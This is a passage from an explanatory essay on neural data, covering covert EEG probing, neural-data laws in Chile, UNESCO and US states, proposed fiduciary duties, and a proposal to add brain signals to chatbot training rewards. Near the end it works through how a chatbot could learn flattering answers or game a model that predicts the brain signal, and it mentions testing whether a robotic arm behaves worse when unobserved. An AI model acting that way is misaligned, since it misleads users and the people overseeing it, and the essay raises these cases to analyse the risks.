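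The same method could reveal things that have nothing to do with the task. A program that controls a screen could insert names, products or statements among ordinary content and record the user's brain responses. In Gherman and Zander's chatbot study, a decoder distinguished false statements from true ones with 62 percent accuracy. If that accuracy held for a new user and the decoder's mistakes were independent, the majority of 25 responses to the same statement would be right about 89 percent of the time. A company could then learn, without asking, whether someone believed a statement. The decoder couldn't detect moral opinions, so repetition wouldn't reveal them.

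Current equipment limits what probing can reveal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that consumer EEG headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress and focus. But recordings can be kept until these limits no longer apply. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's neural data bill, asking what people will be able to read in five years from data collected today.

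### Rules on neural data

Chile's Supreme Court ruled in August 2023 that Emotiv had failed to protect the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought its EEG headset. Girardi's free licence gave him no access to his recordings but allowed Emotiv to keep and share them. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, describes the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026).

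In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*). According to a guide by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO, governments should require explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies, and consumer devices should have simple ways to opt out. The Recommendation also covers eye tracking, heart rate and other data that can reveal mental states, so replacing EEG with another sensor wouldn't avoid it. Under the Recommendation, governments should also address nudging and "closed-loop environments", which seem to include a device that adapts to its user's brain responses.

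The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and can't directly regulate medical devices. Six states have passed their own neural data laws. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware followed in September 2026.

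These laws differ in ways that matter for a device that learns from EEG:

- **Colorado** covers only data used for identification, according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025). An arm that uses EEG just to judge its own movements might fall outside the law.
- **Connecticut** covers any information generated by measuring the central nervous system, as Spivack and Victory (2025), in *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*, report. Most of its law took effect in July 2026.
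- **Montana** has detailed requirements for express consent, including for research use. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls its rules the most extensive of the state laws at that time.
- **Delaware** will require both consent and a reasonable need for the data from January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* adds that consumers will be able to see what a company has inferred about them. That could include a preferred distance learned from EEG.

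The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, including neural data privacy, freedom of thought and the right to change one's decision about neurotechnology. It leaves the definitions to a report due in January 2027. A separate Vermont privacy law, which takes effect in 2028, exempts some health-care data. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) suggests that companies supplying patients through the health-care system might qualify for an exemption, so the law could treat a prescribed assistive arm differently from one sold in a shop.

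According to the Colorado Sun, the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect neural data but don't regulate the algorithms that use it. The arm that spills drinks behind the bed could comply with such rules if its user had agreed to the recording and the company kept the data secure. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data as a category is insufficient, and Muñoz wants rules that depend on how people use the data. Such a rule could allow a recording to be used to adjust an arm's path but forbid an insurer to search it for signs of poor attention.

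### A duty to act for the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that companies offering such systems owe their users fiduciary duties, like those of a doctor or lawyer. The duties would be care, confidentiality and loyalty, where loyalty means that the company must not put its own profit above the user's interests. Their draft statute would apply these duties to any business that collects or processes neural data. It would also require the business to be able to explain substantial decisions that AI makes from that data.

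A duty of care would require a company to test whether its robotic arm behaves worse when nobody is watching, even if the user had consented to the terms. The duty would also cover long-term effects, such as the user becoming dependent on the device.

It is difficult to decide what the user's best interests are. If the exoskeleton's wearer wants to stop stretching, a loyal company might respect that decision or might encourage them to continue. To address this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users overrule or modify the system's decisions. They also want outside oversight, because a company under financial pressure could change its own safeguards.

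### Training general AI models on brain data

Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposes using brain data far beyond assistive devices. He suggests recording the brain activity of the people who rate chatbots' answers and adding it to the reward, which for an answer *y* to a request *x* would be

*r*(*x*, *y*) + α*B*(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)].

Here *r* is the reward learned from ratings, *B* is a number derived from the brain's response, and α is the weight on *B*. The last term penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

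Suppose an accurate answer has *r* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.2, a flattering one has *r* = 0.6 and *B* = 0.9, and the last term is the same for both. With α = 0.2, the accurate answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.78. With α = 0.5, the flattering one scores higher, 1.05 to 0.90. That is an improvement only if *B* measures what the reader values and not just what excites them. Nobody could read every answer during training, so another model would often have to predict *B*. The chatbot could then learn to write answers that this second model scores highly but no reader would like.

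The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiment. Donoso cites Zhang and colleagues' work on generated images as possible early evidence, but it is unclear how much the EEG contributed to their results. The right signal would also be difficult to measure, because one of the regions he suggests, the ventral striatum, lies too deep in the brain for EEG to record well. Functional MRI can measure its activity, but the rater would have to lie still in a scanner.

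Donoso calls for stronger consent procedures and protection for freedom of thought. He also suggests that people's reactions while using AI models could become training data, and that future discoveries could make new signals readable in existing recordings. He sees the latter as an advantage, but it worried Kipp. Someone who agrees to a recording today can't know what it will later reveal, so a company would need to ask again before using it for a new purpose.
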